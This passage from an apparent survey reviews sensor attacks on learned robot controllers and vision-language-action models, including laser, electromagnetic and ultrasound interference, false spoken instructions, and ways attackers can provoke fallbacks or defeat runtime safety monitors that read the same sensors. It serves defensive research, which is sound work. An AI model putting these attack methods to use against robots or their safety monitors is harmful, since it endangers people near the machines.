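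*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proved that even among policies with memory, there may be none that is best from every starting state. The attacker can also adapt, for example by misreporting the states that the policy would otherwise use to work out where it is. The paper's algorithm computes approximately optimal strategies for both sides from a given starting state. Its largest test, on the Atari game Freeway, looked 12 steps ahead, which is about a quarter of a second for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Memory doesn't help against a perfect illusory attack, because the whole history looks normal.

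Most recent methods still use one of these two approaches. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the field into penalty-based and attack-driven training, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives new robustness limits for penalty-based training. One newer attack-driven method picks the most harmful action first and then looks for a false observation that would provoke it, which makes the attacker's search much easier when the observations are images. Sun and colleagues point out that recent diffusion-based defences can withstand attacks confined to B(s), even when the set is large. Their own attack got past those defences because it was not confined to B(s).

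### Are sensor attacks small?

In theory B(s) can contain any false observation, but in experiments it is usually a small box in which each channel can be wrong by at most ε. For the four robots in the table, ε was between 0.05 and 0.15 after rescaling, which normally means dividing each channel by its typical spread. If a gyroscope's readings typically vary by 0.5 radians per second, an ε of 0.075 allows an error of about 0.04 radians per second. The false turn that stopped the Go2 robot in all 16 runs was 0.3 radians per second, eight times as large.

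The box is also harsher than most real attacks in some ways. The adversary knows the true state, can change every channel at once and can choose a new error at each step. It can also apply a lasting bias below ε. A good score against this adversary is therefore evidence of robustness to many kinds of small errors, but little evidence of robustness to one large error in one sensor.

In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant offset to one input channel of a Hopper policy at a time. Without an offset, the policy's reward was 3,548. An offset of 0.1 reduced the reward by at most 8%, whichever channel it was in. At 0.4, an offset in the torso's angular velocity cut the reward to 415, while the same offset in the torso's angle did not reduce it. The most vulnerable channel depended on the size of the offset. At 0.2, it was the torso's height, where the offset cut the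 reward to 2,169, compared with 3,396 for angular velocity.

The experiment tested one policy, with 20 episodes per offset and only positive offsets, so the ranking of the channels may not carry over to another robot. But it shows that a test with small errors can miss a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues propose giving each channel its own limit, which changes with the state. They choose the largest limits that keep the predicted loss of reward within a set tolerance. These limits only approximately hold the actual loss to the tolerance, but engineers can also use them to see which sensors a policy depends on most.

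#### Why a bigger set is not enough

No training, even with a much larger B(s), can teach a policy to distinguish two states that produce the same reading from that reading alone. Suppose a balancing robot has one tilt sensor, whose reading may be wrong by up to 3°. The sensor can read zero when the robot is leaning 2° to the left or 2° to the right. A policy that acts only on that reading has to respond in the same way to both leans, although they require opposite corrections. It needs another sensor or a memory of earlier readings to tell them apart.

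When B(s) is very large, the penalty pushes the policy to ignore the sensor and take the same action whatever it reads. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained a walking policy with random noise on one sensor. The policy similarly learned to ignore that sensor and became much less sensitive to its failures. A version trained without noise did badly when the sensor was stuck at zero or at a large constant value. Ignoring the sensor worked well because the policy didn't need it for walking.

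Another controller in the study ignored every sensor and moved the joints in a fixed rhythm. Sensor failures did not affect it, but external pushes did.

Training on persistent errors matches sensor bias better than training on noise that changes at every step. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with distance sensors on its feet. In training, the simulated sensors had a static offset as well as two kinds of noise, and the policy had a memory. Such a policy could learn to correct an offset by comparing each reading with what happens when the foot lands. The aim was to cope with ordinary inaccuracy in real sensors, but an attacker could choose a larger offset than any in training.

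### Hiding sensors during training

Masked training hides some readings at random, so the policy has to learn to act on the rest. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a four-legged robot. The network receives 49 values at each of the last 15 time steps, 735 in total. Training hid three quarters of these in the first stage and half in the second.

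The scores here are rewards relative to those of a teacher policy that had perfect information from the simulator. The masked policy scored 0.97 with all its data and 0.94 with half of it hidden. Similar networks trained without masking scored up to 1.01 with complete data, so masking reduced reward only slightly in normal operation. However, the training took hours, and the full network needed too much computing power to run on the robot. The robot instead used a version with 71% fewer inputs, after further training.

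Hiding half of the values at random is a fairly easy test, because about seven of the 15 recent values from each channel are still visible. Liu and colleagues also removed whole types of data. The policy could do without its gyroscope, foot contact sensors or joint velocities, but joint positions and the direction of gravity mattered much more.

A robot that can walk without gyroscope readings may still fall if those readings are false. The network relies on its other inputs when a value is missing, but it uses a false value as it would a correct one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy needs a separate module to find defective sensors and mask them. Training with masked inputs therefore makes correct fault detection more useful, but doesn't replace it.

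Software can also turn a missing value into a false one by filling the gap with a zero, which is a valid reading for most sensors. Raffin and colleagues' stuck-at-zero test shows the effect of this substitution. A special placeholder can also cause problems. In a variant of the masked policy that used one, the score fell to 0.30 when nothing was hidden, apparently because the network had come to depend on placeholders.

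### Sensor attacks on vision-language-action models

VLA models pose a harder problem because their main input is an image, and interference can alter much of it at once. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these models: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. OpenVLA uses a single camera image, while the other three use several cameras.

The researchers recreated eight attacks from earlier work. Six affect the camera: a blinding laser, a projected image, coloured stripes caused by a laser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, truncation caused by electromagnetic interference, and blur caused by ultrasound that disrupts the image stabiliser. The other two affect the microphone. One drowns out the spoken instruction, and the other adds a false instruction not to move.

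Most of the tests ran in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves household objects. Of its four task suites, Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal keeps the scene and changes the instruction, and Long has tasks with several stages. Software altered the images at three strengths.

In the truncation attack, a band of rows disappears, everything below it moves up, and a copy of the bottom rows fills the gap. At full strength the missing band runs from 30% to 60% of the way down the picture. The image keeps its normal size and every pixel is legal, so a check of size and range would pass it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack and under strong truncation:

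| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 84.7 → 0.4 | 88.4 → 0.0 | 79.2 → 8.4 | 53.7 → 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 96.4 | 98.4 → 54.8 | 97.9 → 87.4 | 94.5 → 26.8 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 95.2 | 98.8 → 94.8 | 95.8 → 70.0 | 85.2 → 44.8 |
| π0-fast | 96.4 → 95.0 | 96.8 → 93.0 | 88.6 → 69.0 | 60.2 → 48.0 |

OpenVLA failed almost completely, and even weak truncation cut its success rate on Spatial to 24%. The multi-camera models did far better, although all three did worse on the long tasks, where an early mistake can make later steps fail.

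Lu and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the extra cameras. That is plausible, but the models also differ in design and training, and OpenVLA-OFT receives the arm's position as well. Testing one model with and without its extra cameras would isolate their effect. Stronger truncation did not always do more harm. OpenVLA-OFT completed 89.8% of the Spatial tasks under medium truncation and 96.4% under strong truncation, perhaps because each of the three strengths removes a different band of the picture.

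The attacks on the microphone suggest that memorization may be another reason for the high scores. With no usable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of the tasks in the Object suite, because each scene there has only one matching task. It completed 10.2% in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorized how scenes, instructions and actions go together. A model that has memorized a movement can finish a familiar task without a clear view of it, which would look like robustness in the simulator.

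### From the simulator to a real arm

The researchers then attacked a real Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone, using real lasers, projected light, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference. They had trained each model further on one hour of human demonstrations of picking up and placing a block. The table shows successes in ten trials:

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
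|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drowned-out instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False instruction | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Some failures could have done damage. The robot arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

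Lu and colleagues describe the agreement between simulation and reality as strong. This is fair for the microphone attacks, where seven of the eight real results fall within the range of the same model's results on the four simulated suites. The exception is π0 with a drowned-out instruction, which completed none of its ten real trials but 4.6% to 27.6% of tasks in simulation. The agreement is poor for the camera attacks on the multi-camera models. Under strong truncation, π0 completed 95.2% of the simulated Spatial tasks but none of its ten real trials. Even at a true success rate of 44.8%, its lowest simulated figure, the probability of ten failures in a row would be only 0.3%. π0-fast completed at least 53.6% of tasks in every suite with simulated electromagnetic stripes, but none with real ones.

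One possible explanation is that the real interference damaged the images more than the simulated version did. The real task was also different, and an hour of demonstrations may have left the models with little experience of anything unusual. The results don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that a high score in this simulator is weak evidence that a VLA model will tolerate a real attack on its camera.

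### Training on the attacks themselves

As a defence, Lu and colleagues first trained the models on normal images, then continued training on a mixture in which 30% of the data was under attack. They chose at random from the six camera attacks and the three strengths. They report that success without an attack fell by an average of only 1.4 percentage points across the four models and four suites, though π0 lost 7.8 points on the long tasks.

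The gains varied widely. On the Object suite with medium-strength attacks, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 0% to 66.6% under ultrasound blur and from 34.0% to 85.2% under laser stripes, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% under truncation. A blurred image still shows roughly where an object is, whereas truncation can remove the object or make it appear in the wrong place, and a model with one camera has little other information to use. OpenVLA-OFT, which has other sources of information, improved from 74.0% to 96.6% in the same truncation test.

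The paper presents this as robustness to disturbances outside the training data, but the test used the same six attacks as the training. Leaving one attack out of training and testing on it would show whether the robustness carries over to new attacks. The results after training also come only from the simulator, with attacks at medium strength. The simulator greatly overestimated how well the untrained multi-camera models would perform on the real arm, so it may overestimate the trained models' performance too.

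### Several kinds of disturbance at once

*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests VLA models on 17 disturbances affecting images, instructions, surroundings and the robot's actions. It then introduces RobustVLA, a training method built on π0.

RobustVLA trains the model to produce the same actions from clean and disturbed inputs, and also to cope with errors in the actions themselves. It doesn't choose input disturbances at random. At training step n, it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

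r + α√(ln n / N)

where r measures how much that disturbance has recently increased the model's error, N is how often training has used it, and α is a constant. The first term favours harmful disturbances, and the second makes sure that training keeps trying the others.

These are some of the results in LIBERO, as percentages of tasks completed:

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with random disturbances | RobustVLA |
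|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Random image noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Confusing instructions | 79.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

Training on random disturbances helped with some problems and made others worse, with no average gain. RobustVLA improved on π0 under all 17 disturbances and lost only half a point when there was no disturbance. It gained much less for colour changes than for dead pixels, which matters because several camera attacks alter colours. Success under pushes on the arm, which were not part of the training, rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

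Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a real arm. On one task with 25 demonstrations, it succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials, compared with 37.5% for the ordinary model, π0. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65.0%, which fits the idea that limited training data contributed to the failures on Lu and colleagues' arm. But Guo and colleagues added the image disturbances in software, so their trials don't test the arm's cameras against physical interference.

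*STRONG-VLA* (2026) also trains VLA models to withstand disturbances to several kinds of input. However, according to *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), making VLA models robust to changes in lighting can leave them insensitive to colour. This is a problem for a robot that has to pick up the red block.

Tests like these can't cover every false image, but a certificate proves mathematically that no error in B(s) can change the action by more than a certain amount. Existing certificates usually apply to one frame at a time, and in a closed loop, errors too small to matter in any single frame can add up. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists extending certificates to whole trajectories as an open problem.

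## Controlling the machine after an alarm

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the machine still has to act, often within a fraction of a second and without a person's help. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver starts to report positions 15 metres too far east. The drone can repair the reading by subtracting 15 metres, or drop the receiver and navigate by its other sensors. It can also predict its position from the last one it trusted and its movements since then. Or it can hand over to a fallback controller, which might simply land. Each response works only under certain conditions:

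| Response | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Repair the reading | The machine has identified the right sensor and knows roughly what it should read |
| Drop the sensor | The machine has identified the right sensor, and the others are enough for the task |
| Predict without it | The starting point is correct, the model is accurate and the attack is short |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | The fallback can work without the false reading, and its goal is safe in that place |

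Many systems combine these responses. A wrong diagnosis does the most harm in the first two. If two sensors disagree and the machine stops using the correct one, it has no other reading to check the false one against.

### How long prediction lasts

An error in the predicted acceleration adds up twice, first into speed and then into position. If the acceleration is wrong by a constant b, then after t seconds the position is wrong by

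½bt²

A constant acceleration bias of 0.05 m/s² gives a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. An error of only 0.3° in a drone's estimate of its own tilt is enough to cause such a bias, because about 0.05 m/s² of gravity is then counted as sideways acceleration.

With this bias, the error reaches 10 metres after 20 seconds. Better equipment with a tenth of the bias extends that to only 63 seconds, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of the bias.

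The prediction also needs a correct starting point, which is hard to guarantee when the detector is slow. DeLorean, the system that traces alarms back to sensors, records the drone's states in windows of equal length. After an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and predicts forward from the end of the previous one. Dash and colleagues found that slow attacks on satellite position could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so they made the windows about that long. If the alarm comes at the end of a 15-second window, a bias of 0.05 m/s² has already produced an error of 5.6 metres when recovery begins. Shorter windows would reduce this error but make it more likely that the stored history contains false data. Even with long windows, an attack that starts just before one ends can leave some false data in the history the system uses for recovery.

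Dropping only the attacked sensors avoids much of the drift, because the others still provide feedback. In the flight where ignoring every sensor sent a drone to 18 metres instead of 10, a second attack came during landing. The drone could not measure its descent speed, so it took about 20 seconds longer to land and came down 15 metres from its destination. With DeLorean, a drone on a similar flight strayed by at most 1.5 metres during the first attack and landed at its destination.

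In simulated flights with one type of sensor under attack, ignoring all sensors made missions 14.5% longer on average, compared with 2.4% for DeLorean. When all five types were under attack, the two methods were the same because both relied on prediction alone, and 82% of missions succeeded. A mission counted as a success if it ended within 10 metres of its destination, so the 82% could include drones that drifted far off course and flew back after the attack stopped.

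An occasional trustworthy position stops the drift altogether. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates drones that recover their positions using anchors, which are independent sources of absolute position. The remaining error was 0.31 metres when a quarter of the anchors were false and 2.27 metres when half were. The increase fits the rule that no method can reliably correct for false readings from half the sources.

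### Repairing what a walking robot senses

Ziegler and colleagues tested repair on the simulated Go2, the four-legged robot that a false turn of 0.3 radians per second had stopped in all 16 runs. They could see the walking policy's inputs and actions, but they did not retrain it or use its internal workings. They built a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and makes predictions people can analyze, to find out which sensor was causing abnormal actions.

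The surrogate splits each action into a gait and a correction. The gait is a repeating pattern for the robot's 12 joints that depends only on the commanded speed and the point in the stride. The correction is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each of 57 inputs. The original policy still produces every action, and the surrogate is only for diagnosis.

The researchers used healthy runs to calculate the normal correction for each joint at 20 points in the stride, and how much each sensor normally contributes to it. When a fault is present, the method flags every correction more than two standard deviations from normal. A sensor's score rises when its contribution pushes a flagged correction further than usual in the abnormal direction, and falls when it pulls the correction back. The method picks the sensor with the highest total score as the suspect.

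Suppose the correction at one knee is normally 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is now 0.08. The gyroscope contributes 0.05 more than usual, a joint sensor contributes 0.02 more, and the reading of gravity's direction contributes 0.01 less. These differences add up to the whole excess of 0.06, and the gyroscope has the highest score. The method selects the reading that best explains the abnormal action, which may not be the reading that looks most unusual, since a push can make many correct readings look unusual.

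If a sensor's readings normally change a lot during a stride, the system replaces them with the healthy average for that point in the stride. For most other sensors, it estimates the bias from a running average of the deviation from normal and subtracts it. Each time step moves the estimate 1% of the way toward the current deviation, so at 50 time steps a second, the system has removed 63% of a constant bias after two seconds. In one example, an offset in a thigh joint sensor made the robot drift sideways, and it walked as commanded in 3 of 16 runs. With repair, it did so in all 16 new runs.

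#### The 640 episodes

The main test used 20 faults, each with 16 random starts, both with and without a push, for a total of 640 episodes of 20 seconds each. The robot had to stay up and keep its average velocity close to the command.

| Method | Walked as commanded | Stayed up |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 259 | 373 |
| Online diagnosis and repair | 382 | 419 |
| Offline diagnosis, then repair | 429 | 467 |
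| Repair with the faulty sensor known | 451 | 494 |
| Diagnosis from the policy's gradients, then repair | 408 | 455 |
| Diagnosis from a boosted-tree surrogate, then repair | 277 | 361 |

Offline diagnosis had an advantage because it used 16 earlier runs with the same fault, while online diagnosis had to work during the run. Online diagnosis could not make its first decision until 5.5 seconds into the run, although every fault was present from the start, and it never raised an alarm in 186 episodes. Some failures in the table have nothing to do with diagnosis or repair. In a similar set of 96 episodes, with and without pushes, healthy robots walked as commanded in only 75.

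The online method raised no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 5.7% per episode, or about ten false alarms an hour.

#### What did not work

The researchers also tried a simple detector that counted how many readings in each second were more than two standard deviations from normal. They set its threshold at the highest count seen in healthy runs. It never fired, so the robot walked in the same 259 episodes as without repair. They did not test other thresholds. A lower one might have caught some faults but also raised false alarms.

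The boosted-tree surrogate, which combines many small decision trees, is a more surprising failure, and it suggests that a surrogate can imitate a policy well and still give useless explanations of what went wrong. It predicted the policy's normal actions as well as the transparent surrogate did, with each explaining about 97.7% of their variation. But it identified the faulty sensor in only 5 of 37 faults, compared with 27 for the transparent surrogate, and its 277 successful episodes are statistically hard to distinguish from the result with no repair.

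Gradients measure how strongly the policy's actions respond to each input, but calculating them requires access to the policy's internals. On the Go2, the gradient method identified 33 of 37 faults, more than the transparent surrogate, but led to fewer successful walks. On two other robots, the Go1 and the ANYmal C, it led to a combined 602 successful episodes out of 704, compared with 570 for the transparent surrogate and 359 without repair. An engineer who has access to the policy's internals may therefore be better off using gradients.

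The size of the improvement on the Go2 is also uncertain, because Ziegler and colleagues chose some of the faults during development based on how the method performed on them in early tests. With offline diagnosis, successful walks rose from 92 to 219 out of 288 for those faults (44 percentage points), but only from 167 to 210 out of 352 for the rest (12 points). The smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much the method would help with other faults.

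#### Faults without an adversary

All of these faults were simulated, affected one sensor at a time and did not change in response to the defence. An adversary could wait for the diagnosis and then disturb a different sensor, because the online system keeps repairing the first one until the run ends. The system also works out the point in the stride from when the front left foot lands. Repair did not help when that foot's contact sensor was faulty. The robot walked in 71 of 96 episodes with repair and 76 without it.

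The rule for subtracting a bias can also fail, because it treats any lasting departure from healthy walking as a sensor error. If a slope or an uneven load made the robot turn, the system could subtract that real turn from the gyroscope's reading.

When a policy acts on camera images, repair means restoring the image. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares restoring every image with restoring only those whose quality looks poor. The disturbances it uses are random noise and blocked areas. A check on image quality would not flag a false image that looks clean.

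### From PID-Piper to SpecGuard

Research on recovery for drones and ground rovers began with methods that replace a sensor's readings. In *Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) used a model of the vehicle to predict what each sensor should report. They called these predictions software sensors and used them in place of the readings from any sensor under attack.

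A year later, *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaced the controller's output instead. Most drones use a PID controller, which corrects an error according to its size, its past total and its rate of change. The researchers found that this controller overreacted to false positions. In one flight, position errors of at most 0.2 metres made the roll angle swing between −10° and 20°.

One recovery method uses a neural network trained on flights without attacks to produce the same commands as the PID controller. The network excludes inputs that fluctuated strongly under attack, such as raw satellite positions, and has a memory that reduces the weight of readings that suddenly depart from earlier ones. Both controllers run throughout the flight. When the accumulated difference between their commands exceeds a threshold, the vehicle follows the network until the two agree again. This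 fallback lets the vehicle continue its mission without identifying which sensor is wrong.

In 30 simulated missions with attacks on satellite position or the gyroscope, PID-Piper completed 25 without a crash, while software sensors completed 4. In the later DeLorean tests, PID-Piper completed every mission when one type of sensor was under attack, but only 20% with two types and none with three.

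These recovery methods tried to prevent a crash or get the drone to its destination, but a drone can do both and still leave its permitted airspace. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) describes an earlier method that saved a drone from a nosedive but then kept it flying at 15 metres, below its minimum altitude of 25 metres.

SpecGuard uses reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy that follows 12 mission rules, such as staying five metres from obstacles and keeping within a set boundary. The researchers wrote each rule as a formula that must hold either throughout the mission or at some point in a given period. They then turned the formulas into graded rewards. For a drone that has strayed d metres and may stray by at most a, the reward is

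1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

up to the limit and zero beyond it. The constant k sets how sharply the reward falls. With a limit of 10 metres and k = 1, the reward is 0.99 at 5 metres and 0.73 at 9 metres, so the policy loses reward before it breaks the rule. The alternative is to give 1 for keeping a rule and 0 for breaking it. Policies trained that way broke the rules in about a quarter of cases even without an attack, while those trained with graded rewards never did.

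The researchers next trained the policy against a simulated attacker that learned when and how strongly to interfere. To keep the training manageable, they used DeLorean's method of reconstructing states from stored history, which made a 50-metre position error much smaller before it reached the policy.

They also compared having the policy fly the drone all the time with having it take over only after an alarm. The takeover version trained in about 5 hours instead of 20 and recovered three times faster, with slightly fewer rule violations, so they chose it for the remaining tests.

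SpecGuard completed 92.1% of 1,200 simulated missions with obvious attacks, but 13.5% of the rule violations that the attacks were meant to cause still occurred. Five earlier methods, including PID-Piper and DeLorean, completed between 37.5% and 46% of the missions. On real vehicles, SpecGuard completed 18 of 20 drone missions and all 20 rover missions.

PID-Piper succeeded 83% of the time in its own tests, and DeLorean over 90% of the time. Both success rates were lower in the SpecGuard tests, which had obstacles in realistic surroundings and required a vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10. SpecGuard's figures could also fall in a test designed by someone else. They apply only to attacks that the researchers created in software, on one type of sensor at a time.

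### What followed

*ARMOR*, a later paper from the same group (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), removes the handover and needs no alarm. The policy always acts on a learned summary of the drone's state. During training, a teacher network produces this summary knowing which sensor is under attack, how strongly and for how long. A student network learns to produce the same summary from past readings alone, and replaces the teacher in flight. The researchers report better safety than conventional methods and some robustness to attacks missing from the training. However, the student still cannot recover information that the readings do not contain.

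Other recent work keeps the alarm but changes the response to it. Andersson and Dán drop sensors according to the probability that each is under attack, partly because they think switching to a separate controller may be too conservative. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the states the drone could plausibly be in and choose the safe action closest to the one its controller proposed.

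*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The system uses a standard equation for how a driver accelerates to calculate how strongly the acceleration should respond to the gap, the car's speed and the difference between the two cars' speeds. If any of these three sensitivities leaves the range found in normal driving, a learned policy takes over. The policy outperformed other recovery methods in six attack scenarios.

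However, TRACER calculates these sensitivities from readings that may be false. If an attacker reports a gap and speeds that would be normal in another traffic situation, all three can stay in range, in which case recovery never starts.

Most fallback controllers also need someone to choose a safe destination before the mission. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model choose one using the drone's camera images. In the paper's example, the drone has to land on one of four buildings, two of them crowded. Separate software would check that the chosen place is safe and reachable. The proposal has not been tested as a system, and it makes the camera another target for the attacker.

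### The cost of reacting to a false alarm

Suppose that a fallback costs C, that ignoring a real attack costs L, and that the probability of a real attack is p. If the fallback always prevents the loss, reacting is worthwhile when

pL > C

If a crash is 50 times as bad as an emergency landing, the drone should land whenever p is above 2%. It should then land even when the alarm comes from the detector in the earlier example, where only about 4% of alarms were real. But that detector raised 90 false alarms an hour, so the drone would almost never complete a flight. A practical system needs a less disruptive response for most alarms.

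The PID-Piper study shows how much the cost can vary. Its researchers flew 30 simulated missions without an attack for each of four methods and counted how often recovery started unnecessarily:

| Method | Unnecessary recoveries | Missions that failed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariants | 7 | 7 |
| SAVIOR | 4 | 4 |
| Software sensors | 6 | 3 |
| PID-Piper | 3 | 0 |

The comparison puts the first two methods at a disadvantage because they are only detectors. The researchers added recovery by letting the vehicle fly on the detector's predictions, but every false alarm then ended a mission that would otherwise have succeeded. The study reports a false positive rate of 0% for PID-Piper because it counts a false alarm only when the mission fails. PID-Piper made three unnecessary recoveries in about an hour and a half of flying, or about two an hour.

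A separate diagnosis step can reject some false alarms before they trigger an unnecessary recovery. In 20 simulated missions with a wind of 15 kilometres an hour, DeLorean's diagnosis rejected most of its detector's false alarms, and only one mission had an unnecessary recovery. With each of three other diagnosis methods, three or four missions had one. Unnecessary recoveries delayed missions by about 1% with DeLorean and more than 10% with the others.

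SpecGuard tested its recovery policy by deliberately triggering it with false alarms. In 500 missions without an attack, the policy broke none of the mission rules. This is good evidence that a fallback can be harmless when the readings are correct.

### When the attacker wants the alarm

An attacker who wants a drone on the ground has no reason to avoid detection if the drone lands whenever it detects an attack. Attackers can also exploit other safety functions that are working as designed. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes a case in which a false position inside a no-fly zone makes a drone land. A phantom obstacle can similarly make a car brake hard on a motorway, where the car behind may hit it.

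Forcing a landing can also be the attacker's whole aim. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues cite Iran's claim that it used a cyberattack to force down an American surveillance drone in 2011. If landing gives the attacker the drone, a fallback that lands does as much harm in a real attack as doing nothing. The inequality above then fails for every p, because landing only adds the harm from false alarms.

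Provoking a fallback is also much easier than steering a machine with false readings. The attacker does not need to know the machine's dynamics, keep several sensors consistent or control the exact size of the error. Crude disruption may be enough, and most laboratory attacks can produce it. For example, some lidars switched themselves off when interference corrupted their motor-speed readings. ArduPilot lands a drone when residuals stay high for more than a second, which could give an attacker rough control over where it comes down.

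An attacker could similarly exploit a machine's ability to drop sensors by conspicuously disturbing a correct sensor, so that the machine drops it and relies on another that the attacker is falsifying more subtly.

One protection is to make the response depend on which sensors still work. A drone that has lost satellite positioning but can still navigate by camera could continue or fly home, and land only if it can no longer control itself. Designers could also require evidence from several independent sensors before the most drastic response, though this would slow the reaction to a real attack on one of them. SpecGuard's false-alarm test comes closest to testing a fallback triggered by an attacker, but the sensor readings in that test were correct, whereas an attacker can keep interfering after the fallback takes over.

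An attacker can also exploit the return to normal control. PID-Piper switches back as soon as its two controllers agree, so an attacker who pulses the interference could make the drone change controllers repeatedly. A fixed wait before switching back would prevent this, but a short burst of interference could then keep the drone on its fallback controller for the whole wait.

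## Safety monitors that read the same sensors

Unlike the recovery methods described so far, which respond to signs of an attack, a safety monitor takes control away from the policy whenever the machine gets too close to an unsafe state, whatever the cause. This is useful with learned policies, because engineers can rarely prove what a large network will do. But the monitor has to work out the machine's state from sensors, usually the same ones the policy reads.

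### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. It has three common forms:

- In a Simplex design, a monitor switches from a high-performance but unverified controller to a simple, verified fallback when the machine nears danger.
- A shield is a rule that lists the safe actions for each state and blocks all others.
- A control barrier function is a function of the state, positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety, that limits how fast the machine may approach that edge.

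The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which replaces the policy's action, with filters that change the action only as much as safety requires.

In each case engineers verify the monitor and the fallback but not the policy. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that this lets a developer retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. They also found a common way to lose this benefit. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed action separately and has a 5% chance of accepting a dangerous one. If the policy can keep proposing actions until one passes, and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting a dangerous action rises to 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50.

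The safety argument for a monitor with a fallback has three premises:

1. The monitor has the machine's true state.
2. It switches to the fallback in time.
3. The fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.

If all three are true, the machine stays safe whatever the policy does. A silent in-range error makes the first one false. Wan and colleagues show that the classical Simplex guarantee is a special case of their own guarantee, in which the monitor observes the state exactly.

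The error can also undermine the premise that the fallback is safe. Engineers prove a fallback safe only from certain states, known as its region of attraction, and the monitor has to switch to it while the true state is still inside that region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate the region while the robot is running, which gives the policy more freedom than a single cautious region would. Even a perfectly calculated region is of little use if the monitor's estimate of the robot's state is wrong. The fallback may also rely on the faulty measurement. Full braking requires no distance measurement, but a drone can't hover without measuring how fast it is turning.

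### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so its monitor brakes whenever the measured distance to an obstacle is below 10 metres. If the true distance is 8 metres but the sensor reads 12, the policy keeps driving and the monitor does not brake. Their agreement is not evidence of safety, because both used the same wrong reading.

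If the reading stays 4 metres too high, the monitor applies the brakes when the obstacle is actually 6 metres away. Even if the brakes work perfectly, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second.

With a 5-metre margin, the vehicle brakes at any reading under 15 metres. Given the same 4-metre error, it starts braking at a true distance of 11 metres and stops 1 metre short of the obstacle. The margin is enough for errors of up to 5 metres, but with a 6-metre error the vehicle hits the obstacle at 3.2 metres per second.

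The drawback is that a vehicle with an accurate sensor also brakes at 15 metres, when 10 would have been enough. A vehicle whose sensor reads 5 metres too low brakes at 20.

A more sophisticated monitor can't avoid this trade-off if it uses the same reading. Suppose one vehicle is 12 metres from an obstacle and has a correct sensor, while another is 8 metres away and has a sensor that reads 4 metres too high. Both sensors read 12 metres. Wan and colleagues prove that monitors face the same limit as attack detectors: the chance of braking in the dangerous case can exceed the chance of braking needlessly in the safe case by at most the total variation between the readings. Here the total variation is zero, so a monitor that misses the danger at most 1% of the time must brake needlessly at least 99% of the time in the safe case. If a second sensor raised the total variation to 0.5, needless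 braking could fall to 49%.

This limit still leaves some ways to operate safely. Engineers might rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by shielding the sensor well enough that its reading can't be off by 4 metres. The vehicle could also choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down early.

### Margins for errors of limited size

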